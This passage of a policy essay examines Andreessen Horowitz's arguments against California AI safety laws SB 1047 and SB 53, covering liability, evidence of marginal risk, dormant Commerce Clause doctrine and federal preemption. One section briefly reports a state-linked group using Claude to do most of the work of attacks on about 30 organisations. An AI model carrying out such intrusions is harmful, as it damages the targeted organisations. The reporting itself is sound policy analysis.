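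The main weakness of relying on criminal law is that it works largely by threatening punishment, which does little to deter attackers who expect to die or never be identified, and can't undo mass casualties. The law also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so police can sometimes act before an attack, but they have to find the plotters first. House Science Committee Democrats, who also opposed SB 1047, suggested preventing attacks another way, through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Those controls could work even against someone using an open model, but they would do nothing about cyberattacks.

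Developers are also best placed to look for danger early, because they have the model before anyone else. Calvin pointed out that the largest companies were already testing for these risks and admitted not knowing what their next models would be able to do. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or about $1.4 million to $12.5 million for the $139 million model in the earlier example. Calvin was a party to the dispute, but even the upper figure would not stop a company that could afford the training.

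Calvin agreed with Wiener that existing tort law covers careless developers as well as malicious users. An open-source licence may disclaim liability to the person who accepts it, Calvin said, but it cannot waive anyone else's rights. He suspected that the industry had drawn too broad a lesson from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. If Calvin was right, Midha's "zero liability" would have required lawmakers to give developers a new immunity, which is hard to reconcile with Ramaswamy's claim that existing law was good enough.

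### The evidence on marginal risk

Casado said in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated a new type of threat from AI. Midha said that AI might make attacks faster and larger but that the methods were the same. Evidence since then has weakened these claims more in cybersecurity than in biology.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, as Midha would have predicted, but AI that greatly reduces the human labour an attack needs adds marginal risk even if every technique is old. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but it could not have banned people running their own copies of a model.

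In April 2026 the company withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release after the model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. This ability makes it hard to argue that a model is no different from a database, though defenders can use it too, which supports Midha's call for investment in defence.

Anthropic's Mythos model also counts against Casado's claim that there was not "a shred" of evidence linking a model's size to its danger. He argued that large general models average out their data and that a small model trained for one harmful purpose would be worse. Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos specifically to find flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Casado was right that small specialised models can be dangerous, but he was wrong to assume that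 general training makes a large model safer.

In biology, the results depend on what researchers measure. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people using it to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. The company could not rule out that the model posed a serious risk, and released it with stronger safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no sign of an overall benefit in laboratory work. In its randomised trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether this was more than chance.

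That trial is the kind of research Casado asked for, and its main result favours his position. It also shows the difficulty with waiting for such research, because participants used mid-2025 models and developers had released better ones by the time the results came out.

### Whether the firm would have accepted any rule on models

Some of the bill's supporters came to think its details hardly mattered to opponents. Aaronson could make sense of the opposition only if people saw the bill as a "stalking horse", a modest first step after which those worried about catastrophe would "kill the whole AI industry". Calvin noticed that opponents had grown louder as the bill got weaker, and he thought many of them wanted to "slam the door shut on model-level regulation" before other states followed California.

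Midha's statements support Calvin. His "core issue" with both the computing threshold and the $100 million floor was that they regulated "the model layer itself", an objection that no change to a threshold could have met. He also warned that the bill would set a precedent for other states. Casado preferred to discuss the "spirit rather than the letter" of the bill because its wording kept changing, and he still opposed it after the August amendments.

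Other statements by the firm were more open to regulation. Ramaswamy's letter objected to particular clauses, several of which the legislature then changed, and offered to keep working with Wiener on a "constructive approach". Casado said that "a hundred percent, we should focus on safety" and named uses of AI that he would regulate. Aaronson therefore went too far in suggesting that people who feared a slippery slope would presumably oppose any attempt to regulate AI. Calvin's narrower reading fits Midha well, but Casado less so. Under Casado's test, a law on models could be justified once someone had shown a marginal risk, whereas Midha's "zero liability" would rule out holding developers responsible whatever the evidence.

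## The constitutional argument, SB 53 and federal preemption

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the Constitution limits how far California may regulate AI models. Ramaswamy made this argument briefly in 2024 against SB 1047, and *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) expanded it into a general case against state laws on AI development.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under it, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, regulate conduct wholly outside its borders, or burden interstate commerce too heavily. Perault and Ramaswamy set aside the rule against discrimination because few AI bills discriminate.

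For the third, courts use Pike balancing, named after a 1970 Supreme Court case. A law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer whom Perault interviewed for a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, gave the example of Iowa's ban on 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard in neighbouring states. Hauliers had to drive around Iowa or reload onto smaller trucks, and the Court did not believe the ban made the roads safer.

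Perault and Ramaswamy concluded that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses, such as fraud and discrimination, within their borders. They added that Congress's inaction does not give states extra power. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, made the same point to a House committee in *Kevin Frazier Testimony*. The point is correct, but states already have broad power to protect their residents. The doctrine also doesn't distinguish between developing a product and using it, and the Supreme Court's latest major case on the subject upheld a law about how farmers raise pigs.

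### The pork case

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the pigs were raised. Producers could follow California's rules on all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. They could also pass some of the cost on to customers.

Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI developers, especially small ones, lack most of these choices. A developer can't easily leave a state, because other companies may build on its model and offer the result there, and anyone can download an open model. It can't split its operations by state, because a safety assessment covers the whole model, not its use in one state. And since the leading models have free versions, there is often "no price to raise". The remaining choice is to comply everywhere, which is hardest for a startup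 with no lawyer. They cited a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12%, compared with less than 5% for large ones.

The point about splitting operations is sound, but the one about prices is weak because the companies that offer free versions also sell subscriptions and business access. Perault and Ramaswamy anticipated that a judge might treat free access as merely a company's preferred way of doing business. They replied that a New York law could then end free access for all Americans, but they gave no estimate showing that compliance costs would be high enough to cause that.

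They also wrote that a majority in the pork case had found the burden on commerce insufficient. According to Mezzina, only four justices thought there was no real burden if producers could change how they did business, and five disagreed. The five justices' view helps the firm, because a developer might then be able to object to high costs even if it had other options. But Mezzina added that, under the rules for interpreting split decisions, lower courts might still have to follow the four. Three justices would have abandoned Pike balancing.

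### What the firm said about SB 53

The September 2025 essay does not mention SB 53. Its examples are California's AB 1018 and Colorado's SB 205, which both address discrimination by automated systems, and New York's RAISE Act, which covers the largest models and is the closest of the three to SB 53. Others soon connected the essay's argument to SB 53. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, for example, included the argument in a survey of the industry's reactions to the law. Perault later connected the two himself when he asked the appellate lawyers about SB 53.

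Andreessen Horowitz does not seem to have formally opposed SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list the firm among the registered opponents on 11 September 2025, and nobody spoke on the firm's behalf at that day's hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The firm may still have lobbied in private. It was more openly active in New York. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that the firm and Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto of the RAISE Act.

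McCune made the firm's most direct comment on SB 53 when Newsom signed it. He said the law included "some thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). But he also said that regulating how companies develop AI risked "squeezing out startups". He told Reuters that the "biggest danger" was the precedent of states leading instead of the federal government, which would create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate (quoted in GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*).

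### Which objections apply to SB 53

The essay's argument about startups mostly fails against SB 53. The law's fullest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that size can afford the legal costs. The lighter duties on smaller companies are unlikely to drive any of them out of the market.

Large companies can also comply everywhere at modest cost, because they can use the same published framework in every state. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. Anthropic supported the bill, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* also noted that most of the companies already shared such documents, though inconsistently.

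Perault and Ramaswamy thought the worst threat to small developers was a ban on releasing a model. The version of the RAISE Act they discussed allowed such a ban, but SB 53 does not. William Jay, another of the appellate lawyers, worried that some state laws forbid a company to market a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures, so it needs "New York or California's permission" to do business elsewhere. That overstates what SB 53 requires. A developer must publish its report on its own website by the time it releases the model, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

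The objection about conduct outside California is stronger. Mezzina contrasted the actual pork law, which regulated sales in California, with a hypothetical ban on raising pigs inhumanely in Iowa if the pork later reached California. He thought the hypothetical ban would raise serious constitutional questions. Parts of SB 53 resemble that ban. A large developer must follow its own safety framework wherever it works. It must also regularly send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, even if it has never offered those models to anyone in the state.

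Wiener told the September hearing that the law "applies when doing business in California". Perault pointed out that SB 53 has no provision limiting it to development or deployment in the state. Courts might read such a limit into the law. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer, said that they sometimes avoid a constitutional problem by interpreting a broadly worded law to cover only products sold or used within the state. But he also said that a state could be vulnerable if it regulated a company's conduct elsewhere just because the company had employees or was registered to do business in that state. Wiener's answer may therefore resolve the problem for a model offered to Californians but not for one used only inside an office in Texas. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so the problem would mainly arise for their competitors.

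Open-source developers have a related complaint, that once they publish a model's weights they cannot block users by location, as a company that runs its own model can. That ability matters because courts became more willing to let states regulate websites once the sites could detect where their visitors were. Mezzina cited a case in which CNN challenged a California law on video captions, and the state replied that CNN could add captions for Californians alone. Mezzina expected courts to ask whether a developer had directed its conduct toward the state. Under SB 53, that question would matter most to an open-source developer with little business in California, and a small developer would owe only the lighter duties.

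Pike balancing also weighs a law's benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that neither AB 1018 nor the RAISE Act contained "a single provision" that strengthened protection against unsafe AI. Yet they had quoted the RAISE Act's requirement that developers use safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had complained that it could keep a model off the market. Their criticism fits SB 53 better, because California doesn't set the standards that a developer's framework must meet. Even safety advocates found SB 53 modest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) called it a first step and "mere transparency". But a law that imposes modest burdens doesn't need large benefits to pass Pike balancing.

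The essay also noted that the federal appeals court covering California had recently found that some social media disclosure laws violated free speech. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements, so it may be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than to one based on interstate commerce.

McCune's patchwork argument doesn't depend on SB 53 being burdensome in itself, because tolerable laws in every state could still add up to an intolerable burden. The committee found differences between SB 53 and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had passed it. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million in California. A company that reported within 72 hours would normally meet both deadlines, but fifty sets of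 definitions and forms would be harder to reconcile.

The firm's bill counts make the patchwork of state laws look larger than it is. Lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but by Perault's own estimate only about 200 became law, and many of those concern the harmful uses that he thinks states should regulate. SB 53 also reduces overlap a little by overriding local rules on frontier models and letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

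### Could companies escape by moving?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive AI companies out of California. Wiener replied in July 2024 that moving would not exempt a company, because the bill, like California's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in the state. To avoid it, a company would have to stop doing business in one of the world's largest economies.

In a16z's August 2024 letter, Ramaswamy answered that the bill did not require any connection with California. Because courts presume that state laws don't apply outside the state, he argued, SB 1047 would not cover developers elsewhere, and companies could avoid it "by moving out of state". A year later, he and Perault drew the opposite conclusion about AB 1018, which was also not expressly limited to California. They warned that a developer in Washington State who never did business in California "could still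 face liability".

A lawyer could offer these as alternatives: the law either applies only within California and drives companies away, or reaches beyond the state and is unconstitutional. But the 2024 letter asserted both, saying that SB 1047 placed "tremendous" burdens on interstate commerce and that developers elsewhere would be free of it. The bill might still burden interstate commerce somewhat, since moving is expensive and California's developers sell to the whole country, but the firm can't fully rely on both arguments. The New York example is easier to reconcile with the letter, because the RAISE Act expressly covered models deployed in New York, wherever the developer was located.

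The firm also changed its account of whether a developer can withdraw from a market. In 2024 Ramaswamy argued that companies might withhold products from California, citing Apple and Meta, which were withholding some AI products from the European Union. In 2025 he and Perault argued that developers could not reliably keep their models out of a state. The two accounts are consistent only if the first is about companies that control access to their products and the second is about open models or models that other companies build on.

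Ramaswamy's evidence that companies would leave was weak. He noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and that companies such as Tesla and HP had moved their headquarters or built major sites elsewhere. These facts concern the general cost of doing business in California. Wiener replied, no more rigorously, that San Francisco "quickly came roaring back" and that Miami and Austin "are not a thing".

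### The missing evidence

In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) conceded that judges "almost never have the data" to do Pike balancing well. The test provides no method for measuring costs and benefits or for comparing unlike things, such as higher business costs and better cybersecurity. They asked whether a law would fail if it imposed $3 of costs for every $1 of benefits, or only if it imposed $4. They noted that in the original Pike case, the Court called the state's interest "minimal" without further analysis.

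Ramaswamy and Perault proposed that every state AI law come with estimates of its costs and benefits and a list of less burdensome alternatives. Government offices would check the estimates every six to twelve months after the law took effect, and companies could report their costs anonymously. The federal government and state attorneys general would present the evidence in court. Ramaswamy and Perault accepted that better evidence might lead courts to uphold some laws as well as strike down others.

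The concession weakens the firm's earlier claims. In 2024 Ramaswamy called SB 1047's benefits to California "essentially nil" without estimating either the benefits or the costs. The 2025 essay said more cautiously that costs "may" substantially outweigh benefits, but it gave no figures for what a frontier safety law would cost. Since a challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, a lack of data will usually help the state.

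### Preemption

A surer way to stop state laws is preemption, in which Congress displaces them with federal law. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (February 2025) wrote that Texas and California had not set America's policy in the space race and should not set its policy on AI models. He discussed a temporary moratorium on state regulation as one option.

House Republicans soon put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill. California House Democrats objected that it would create a regulatory gap because it offered no federal alternative. The Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a 2026 conversation with Perault, McCune said that the moratorium "almost got done", which overstates how close it came, given the vote. He and Perault were right that it would have spared state laws that apply to everyone,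 such as ordinary fraud statutes, but it would still have stopped states from enforcing many laws written specifically for AI. Perault said that the firm would accept AI-specific state laws too, if they targeted harmful uses.

Wiener responded to calls for federal leadership by arguing that Congress might never provide it. He told the September 2025 hearing that a single federal law would be ideal, but that Congress had "never passed even a basic data privacy law" and he did not expect one soon. The Governor of California (2025) presented SB 53 as filling the same gap. Congress's inaction doesn't answer the constitutional argument, but it is a good reason not to block state laws before a federal one exists.

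In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, including on dormant Commerce Clause grounds. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed courts to strike the laws down or Congress to preempt them. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The next month Wiener said that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued that it was too weak to be one.

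In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in federal court over SB 205, partly on dormant Commerce Clause grounds. SB 205 deals with discrimination by AI systems, so the case is at best an indirect test of SB 53.

The White House also published a framework for Congress that proposed preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keeping the states' traditional powers, including control over zoning. Perault welcomed the framework's focus on laws about AI development. McCune compared the firm's position to financial regulation, where federal and state authorities share the work, and asked whether anyone would abolish the Securities and Exchange Commission and let California set the rules. The comparison supports creating a federal AI regulator much more than it supports removing state rules while there isn't one. McCune also predicted that without a federal standard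 the United States would lose the AI race to China, but he did not explain how laws like SB 53 would cause that.

The line between use and development is also hard to draw in practice. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He alleged that the company had misled the public, the kind of consumer-protection claim Perault wants states to bring. But he also alleged that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If that is true, the danger came from the developer's own work, before any customer misused a model.

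Congress has considered a compromise close to the firm's position. A bipartisan House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that three later proposals would each create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but that none would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed any of them in that form, California could still add stricter rules.
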